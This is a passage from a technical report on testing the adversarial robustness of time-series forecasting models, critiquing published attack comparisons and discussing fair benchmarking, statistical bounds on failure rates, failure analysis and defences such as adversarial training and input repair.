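A small penalty seems to help a lot, raising the GA from 57% to 97% and grey wolf from 10% to 62%. Zarzecki and Arabas think the penalty pulls the population towards small perturbations that still fool the classifier. But the GA's successful perturbations were no smaller with the penalty, and grey wolf's were more than twice as large.

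The timing of the successes suggests another explanation. The paper reports the average number of queries before the first success, and without a penalty this is exactly 1.0 for every optimiser in the table, with no variation. If the figure counts individual queries, then in every attack either the first candidate fooled the classifier or none did, which is very unlikely with random candidates. The figure more likely counts rounds. Either way, every success came from the initial random population or the first moves after it.

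The fitness scores support the same conclusion. The GA's best score averaged 1.69 without a penalty and 2.63 with α at 0.1. A penalty can only lower a candidate's score, so the best candidates from the penalised search would have averaged at least 2.63 without it. An unpenalised search of the same region should have been able to find them too. It probably stopped early or failed in some other way that the paper does not explain. The jump from 57% to 97% is therefore weak evidence that a size penalty helps.

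It may be better evidence that search outperforms random sampling. If the successes without a penalty came from the first random candidates, random noise was enough to fool the classifier on more than half the images. In that case, the GA's later rounds added about 40 percentage points to the success rate. A random baseline with 250,000 queries would have settled this, because more random candidates might also have fooled the classifier on more images.

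The penalty's weight affects the results. The GA did best at a weight of 0.1 and grey wolf at 1 or above, so testing both at a single weight could reverse their ranking. The best weight also depends on the limit on how much each value can change. When that limit was 0.1, the GA succeeded on 61% of images at a weight of 0.1 and 82% at a weight of 1.

The samples are small. The CIFAR-10 table evidently covers 77 images, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/77, and the results for larger images are consistent with a sample of only 20. Zarzecki and Arabas ran each optimiser 100 times per image but do not report how much the success rate varied between runs.

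Zarzecki and Arabas also argue that these attacks need global search because the problem has many local optima. Their evidence is that a simple local search gave different answers from different random starts. The search changes one pixel value at a time until the classifier fails, then shrinks each change as far as it can. But its answers can differ even when there is only one optimum. Suppose an attack succeeds when two changes add up to at least 1. The smallest Euclidean perturbation is 0.5 and 0.5, but a search that reaches 0.9 and 0.1 can't shrink either change alone without making the attack fail. The different answers may therefore come from the weakness of the local search. The paper also does not compare the local search's success rate with those of the seven optimisers.

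None of these percentages should carry over directly to forecasting. A classifier fails as soon as a wrong class scores higher than the right one, so random noise is often enough to cause an error when an image lies near a decision boundary. In forecasting, testers usually look for a large error in the predicted value, and the effects of random changes to many readings tend to cancel out.

### Designing a fair comparison

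A fair comparison should give every method the same query budget and count any queries used to rank seeds or train a surrogate. Reporting results at several points, such as 500, 5,000 and 30,000 queries, is more useful than reporting only the final result, because SimBA may do better at first and a population search may do better later.

All methods should start from the same seeds and use the same limits, validity rules and fitness function. Guo and colleagues point out that an attack can appear to need fewer queries if it succeeds less often or makes larger changes, so comparisons should report the query count, success rate and size of the changes together. Averaging queries over successful runs alone is especially misleading. INFO, for example, averaged only 1.0 or 1.1 queries at the 0.2 limit but succeeded on only about half the images.

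The baselines should include the best of as many random candidates as the population search evaluates, and at least one low-compute search, such as SimBA or ZOO. If the weights are available, a gradient attack can help show how much the black-box methods missed. Each baseline also needs to be well tuned. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that its model-free attacks caused at least 33% more error than PGD, but only against PGD with a small step size. In Ding and colleagues' tests, AutoZOOM succeeded more often than white-box PGD (52.3% compared with 41.6%). An attack with estimated gradients shouldn't normally beat one with exact gradients, so PGD may have been badly tuned.

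Every method should get the same number of tuning runs, on seeds that are not used in the final tests. The final tests need repeated runs on each seed, because both population search and SimBA depend on random choices. The report should show the spread as well as the mean. On large images, SimBA needed an average of 1,665 queries but a median of 944, because a few difficult images raised the average.

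The tester can measure how much the population helps by also running the search with a population of one. This version mutates the current window, keeps the change if the fitness improves, and repeats until it has used as many queries as the full GA. If the full GA does no better, its extra candidates and crossover did not help on that model.

With five methods, 50 seeds, ten runs per seed and 30,000 queries per run, the comparison would take 75 million queries. At one millisecond per query, that is about 21 hours.

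## What a found failure shows about the model

Hu and colleagues call a forecasting system robust if no disturbance up to a set size moves any of its predictions by more than a set amount. That is a claim about every admissible window, so one failure is enough to disprove it. Suppose a search changes the readings by up to 1% and raises an RUL prediction from 112 cycles to 142. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, the model is not robust at this limit, provided that:

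1. The model returns the same prediction when the tester submits the window again.
2. The window obeys the limits and the physical rules.
3. The reference value is still the right one for the altered window.
4. The tester fixed the tolerance before seeing the result.

Premise 1 can fail with forecasters that draw random samples. If repeated predictions for one window vary with a standard deviation of 2 cycles, the highest of 30,000 predictions will be about 8 cycles too high even if no perturbation has any effect. Running the model a few dozen more times on the window that gave the highest prediction, and averaging the new results, removes most of this error. Premise 3 fails when the perturbation represents a real change in the engine.

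If all four premises hold, the worst error within the limits is at least 30 cycles, but it could be 31 or 300. Lower bounds like this aren't enough to rank two models. If the same search finds an error of 30 cycles in Model A and 22 in Model B, B may still have the larger worst case, on an input the search never tried.

### When the search finds nothing

When a search finds no failure, the model may be robust or the search may have stalled. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* gives an example of a misleading stalled search in birth forecasting. The model's average error was 379.1 births on unaltered data, and a gradient attack raised it only to 379.5, which on its own would suggest that the model was almost immune. But an attack that needed no access to the model, and used a formula to set the size of the altered input, raised the error to 922.4.

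Some searches improve the forecast. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, five of the eight existing attacks lowered the error of a road-traffic forecaster called SegRNN compared with its error on unaltered data. The paper's own attack raised the error by 4%.

To prove that no failure exists, a tester must mathematically derive an upper bound on how far the forecast can move. This is easy for a linear forecaster, because the largest possible movement is the limit on the change to each reading times the sum of the absolute weights. The tester can therefore check an optimiser by fitting a linear model to the same windows, running the search on it and comparing the result with the known worst case. If the search reaches only 40% of the maximum on the linear model, it has probably fallen well short on the neural network too.

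Upper bounds for neural networks are often too loose to help. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* proves one for randomised smoothing, which averages a model's forecasts over many noisy copies of the input. For any threshold, a perturbation can change the probability that the smoothed forecast falls below it by at most

(√d / σ) · ‖δ‖

where d is the number of series, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the perturbation. With ten series and σ = 0.1, a perturbation of size 0.01 could shift the probability by up to 32 percentage points. Above a size of about 0.032 the bound passes 100% and guarantees nothing.

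### What random sampling can prove

Independent random sampling gives a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on the probability of failure. Suppose a tester draws 30,000 perturbations from a fixed distribution and none causes a failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/30,000, so the tester can be 95% confident that p is below about 1 in 10,000. The method also works when some perturbations cause failures. Three failures in 30,000 draws would put the limit at about 1 in 3,900.

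A population search gives no such bound, because each round's candidates depend on the scores from earlier rounds. If the population settles around one perturbation by round 10, the remaining 27,000 queries test the model on nearly the same window. Only the initial population, if drawn independently, counts as a random sample, and 300 candidates without a failure give an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate.

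Whole searches can be independent, though. If a tester picks 60 seeds at random, runs a separate search on each and finds nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that the same search would succeed on fewer than about 5% of seeds. This bound applies only to that optimiser and budget, and a better optimiser might succeed on every seed.

The random-sampling bound depends just as heavily on the sampling distribution. In the earlier example, the prediction rises by one unit for each of 864 readings raised to its limit. If the tolerance is 90 units and every reading varies independently and uniformly between its limits, the prediction moves by more than 90 units only about once in nine million draws. A sample of 30,000 would almost certainly contain no failures, and the resulting bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate would be correct. But a single sensor that reads high by the permitted amount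 for all 96 time steps moves the prediction by 96 units, which exceeds the tolerance, and an attacker who controls every reading can move it by 864.

### Worst case, average and chance of failure

The 864 units are the worst-case error near one input, which a population search tries to approach from below. Most published tables instead give an average over many windows, each with its own perturbation. An average error of 10 cycles could mean 10 cycles in every window, or 100 cycles in a tenth of them and none in the rest. Neither the worst case nor the average measures how often the model will fail in service, where most windows will contain no deliberate perturbation.

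Hu and colleagues define a quantity closer to the chance of failure, which they call global robustness. It divides the possible inputs into regions and adds up

R = sum over all regions of (probability of the region) × (local robustness in the region)

Local robustness is the probability that the model's prediction for a window drawn from the region is within the tolerance. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation for an engine monitor.

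| Operating state | Share of windows | Local robustness | Share of all windows that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady running | 90% | 99.9% | 0.09% |
| Start-up | 9% | 98% | 0.18% |
| Close to failure | 1% | 60% | 0.40% |

R is 99.33%, so the model fails on 0.67% of windows. About 60% of those failures come from the close-to-failure state, which accounts for only 1% of windows. If the fleet is older than the recorded data suggests and 3% of its windows are in that state, the model's overall failure rate more than doubles.

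An adversarial search doesn't supply all that a tester needs to estimate R. The tester needs the probability that an input in service falls in each region, which Hu and colleagues take from the training data, and a realistic distribution of windows inside each region. Each region also has to be small enough for one target output to apply throughout, so there may be many regions. Bounding the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 in each of 1,000 regions would take 30 million random samples. Hu and colleagues report no value for R. HERO ranks seeds by a score they call approximate global robustness, which goes up as the model becomes more sensitive.

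If a region's distribution can produce the window where a failure was found, local robustness in that region is below 100%, but it could still be 99.9999%. Even rare failures add up over many predictions. A monitor that predicts once a minute makes 1,440 predictions a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one failure a week on average. The failures may come in bursts because successive windows overlap.

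### Reading a set of failures for causes

Comparing many failures may reveal a cause that a single failure would not. Many of the changes in a perturbation that causes a failure have no effect, so the tester should begin by removing them. The tester resets one sensor's series to its recorded values, queries the model again and keeps the reset if the failure persists. Suppose a perturbation raises an RUL prediction by 30 cycles. If resetting the fan speed leaves the rise at 30 and resetting the temperature cuts it to 4, the changed temperature readings are responsible. If resetting either temperature or pressure alone removes the whole rise, the failure depends on the changes to both. The same test works on blocks of time steps.

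Failure counts need a baseline. If 30 of 40 failures come from high-load windows, that suggests a weakness at high load only if fewer than three quarters of the seeds were high-load windows. Zhang and colleagues looked for weak time steps by recording the 25 most sensitive of the 128 in each window. A step with no special importance would make that list about 20% of the time, so only steps that appear much more often deserve attention.

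Window length can also matter. When Zhang and colleagues let a gradient attack change half of each window, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps increased the forecasting error more than sevenfold, even though longer windows improved ordinary accuracy. But the longer window also let the attack change 256 readings instead of 64, so the extra length isn't necessarily a weakness in itself. A tester could separate the two effects by keeping the number of altered readings fixed.

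The way the error changes over the forecast can also help identify the cause. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* analyses a model that feeds its own predictions back in to forecast further ahead. If that feedback loop is unstable, a small early error can grow exponentially with the horizon. A failure that starts small and grows at every step therefore suggests a problem with the feedback, whichever sensor triggered it.

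A search may also return fifty near-copies of the same failure. To check, the tester can remove the unneeded changes from each failure, as above, and group the failures that rely on the same sensors and time steps. For two failures from the same seed, the tester can also query ten windows evenly spaced between them. If all ten fail, the two failures probably belong to the same weak region. If the prediction recovers in the middle, they may belong to separate regions, although a single curved region could produce the same result.

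Patterns in the failures can also come from the search. PSO with clipping leaves many readings at their limits, ARO's hiding move can pull perturbations towards zero, and an attack that changes only the last quarter of the window will find every failure there. The earlier check with random fitness scores gives a baseline. If 80% of the readings in the failures are at their limits, compared with 78% in the runs with random scores, that pattern is little evidence about the model. Running a different optimiser on the same seeds also helps, because a real weakness should usually appear in both sets of failures.

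### Do failures carry over to other models?

If a perturbation also worsens other models' forecasts, the failure may come from the data or from something the models share. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* tested this with four forecasters. The table shows the resulting increases in squared error on electricity consumption data.

| Forecaster used to build the perturbation | Increase on that forecaster | Average increase on the other three |
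|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | 14.8% | 11.4% |
| FreTS | 15.5% | 10.9% |
| TimesNet | 24.2% | 5.6% |
| iTransformer | 55.6% | 4.1% |

The more a perturbation damaged the forecaster it was built on, the less it damaged the others. Ranking the forecasters by these two kinds of damage also gave exactly opposite orders on road traffic, but not on the electricity-transformer data. The pattern is partly due to iTransformer, which was easy to disturb and counts towards every average in the last column except its own. Perturbations built on FreTS raised iTransformer's error by 17.5%, more than they raised FreTS's own. Still, most of the damage to iTransformer in the last row seems to be specific to that model.

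Transfer can also be weak when two models use different inputs. *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* altered one electricity series to worsen the forecast of another. A perturbation built on the multivariate model itself raised the forecast loss from 0.288 to 0.390, while one built on a model that takes only a single series as input raised it to 0.322, about a third of the increase. A smaller effect is expected because the single-series model contains no information about how one series affects the other.

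When an owner replaces a model, rerunning the old failures on the new one is well worth doing because each takes only one query. The owner quickly learns something important if the new model fails on them too, but a model that passes may still fail on other inputs.

### Retraining, and why the search must start again

The usual repair for sensor faults is adversarial training, which retrains the model on altered windows with their original answers. Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked forecasters with FGSM and BIM and defended them with adversarial training and model hardening. They report that the defences cut the root mean square error by 72.41% on electricity data and 94.81% on a ten-year record of hard-disk failures.

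Those percentages are hard to interpret by themselves. If they compare attacked models before and after the defence, the hard-disk error was about 19 times as large before the defence as after it. A large reduction may just mean that the attack had greatly increased the error. The figures also don't show whether the team computed new perturbations for the defended models, which matters because a model can learn to handle the perturbations in its training data and still fail on others nearby.

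*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* compared three defences at several attack strengths: training on noisy data, randomised smoothing, and mini-max, which trains the forecaster and an attack generator against each other. The table shows the forecast loss on electricity data under the paper's stronger attack.

| Other series the attack may alter | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Mini-max |
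|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 0.574 | 0.458 | 0.808 |
| 9 | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

All three defences helped when the attack could alter nine series but made things worse when it could alter only one. Testing at a single attack strength could therefore have suggested either that the defences help or that they do harm.

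The mini-max column also contains evidence of a weak search. Any perturbation that alters three series is still allowed when the limit is nine, so the worst-case loss can't fall as the limit rises. Yet the reported loss fell from 0.808 to 0.647. If both figures come from the same trained model, the attack with the looser limit missed a perturbation that causes a higher loss, possibly because it was steering the forecast towards a target instead of maximising this loss directly. Testers can check for such reversals without making extra queries.

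More recent results, from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (April 2026), are modest. The researchers trained a forecaster normally, attacked it with gradients until a separate detector would have raised an alarm, and fine-tuned it on the altered windows. The table gives mean absolute errors.

| Dataset | Unaltered, before | Attacked, before | Unaltered, after | Attacked, after |
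|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

After fine-tuning, error under attack fell by about 5%, 16% and 3%. But on river flow, the attack added 1.44 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.75 afterwards, so the model became more accurate overall and also more sensitive to the attack. On births, the attack had added almost nothing before fine-tuning, so there was little to repair. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself, and a control model given the same amount of extra training on unaltered data would show how much. The results include the attack that raised the births error to 922.4 only for the original model, under a different detector, so they don't show whether fine-tuning would have helped against it.

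A retrained model therefore needs a new search, from seeds not used in the retraining. Rechecking the old failures, as the aircraft study did, shows only that those failures are gone. The new search should have at least the original budget and cover several limits. It should also use a second kind of optimiser, because retraining can make a model harder for one method to search without making it safer. If the new search finds failures, the tester can add them to the training data and repeat the process, but each round requires more training and another full set of queries.

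Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for large pretrained forecasters. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) also warn that it can overfit to known attacks. They leave the forecaster unchanged and repair its input. A detector flags suspicious windows of electricity readings. For each one, the system finds a similar clean window in the same customer's history and uses it to set how strongly to filter the suspect readings. Detection and repair took 7.95 milliseconds on average and 14.50 at worst, within the 16-millisecond limit the team took from an industry standard.

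The repair reduced the difference between altered and clean inputs by up to 83%, measured as relative squared error. If that measure is squared, as its name implies, about 41% of the original change remains even in the best case. The measure also compares readings, not forecasts, and a small remaining change can cause a large forecast error if it affects the readings the model is most sensitive to. A tester should therefore run the search on the detector, repair step and forecaster together.
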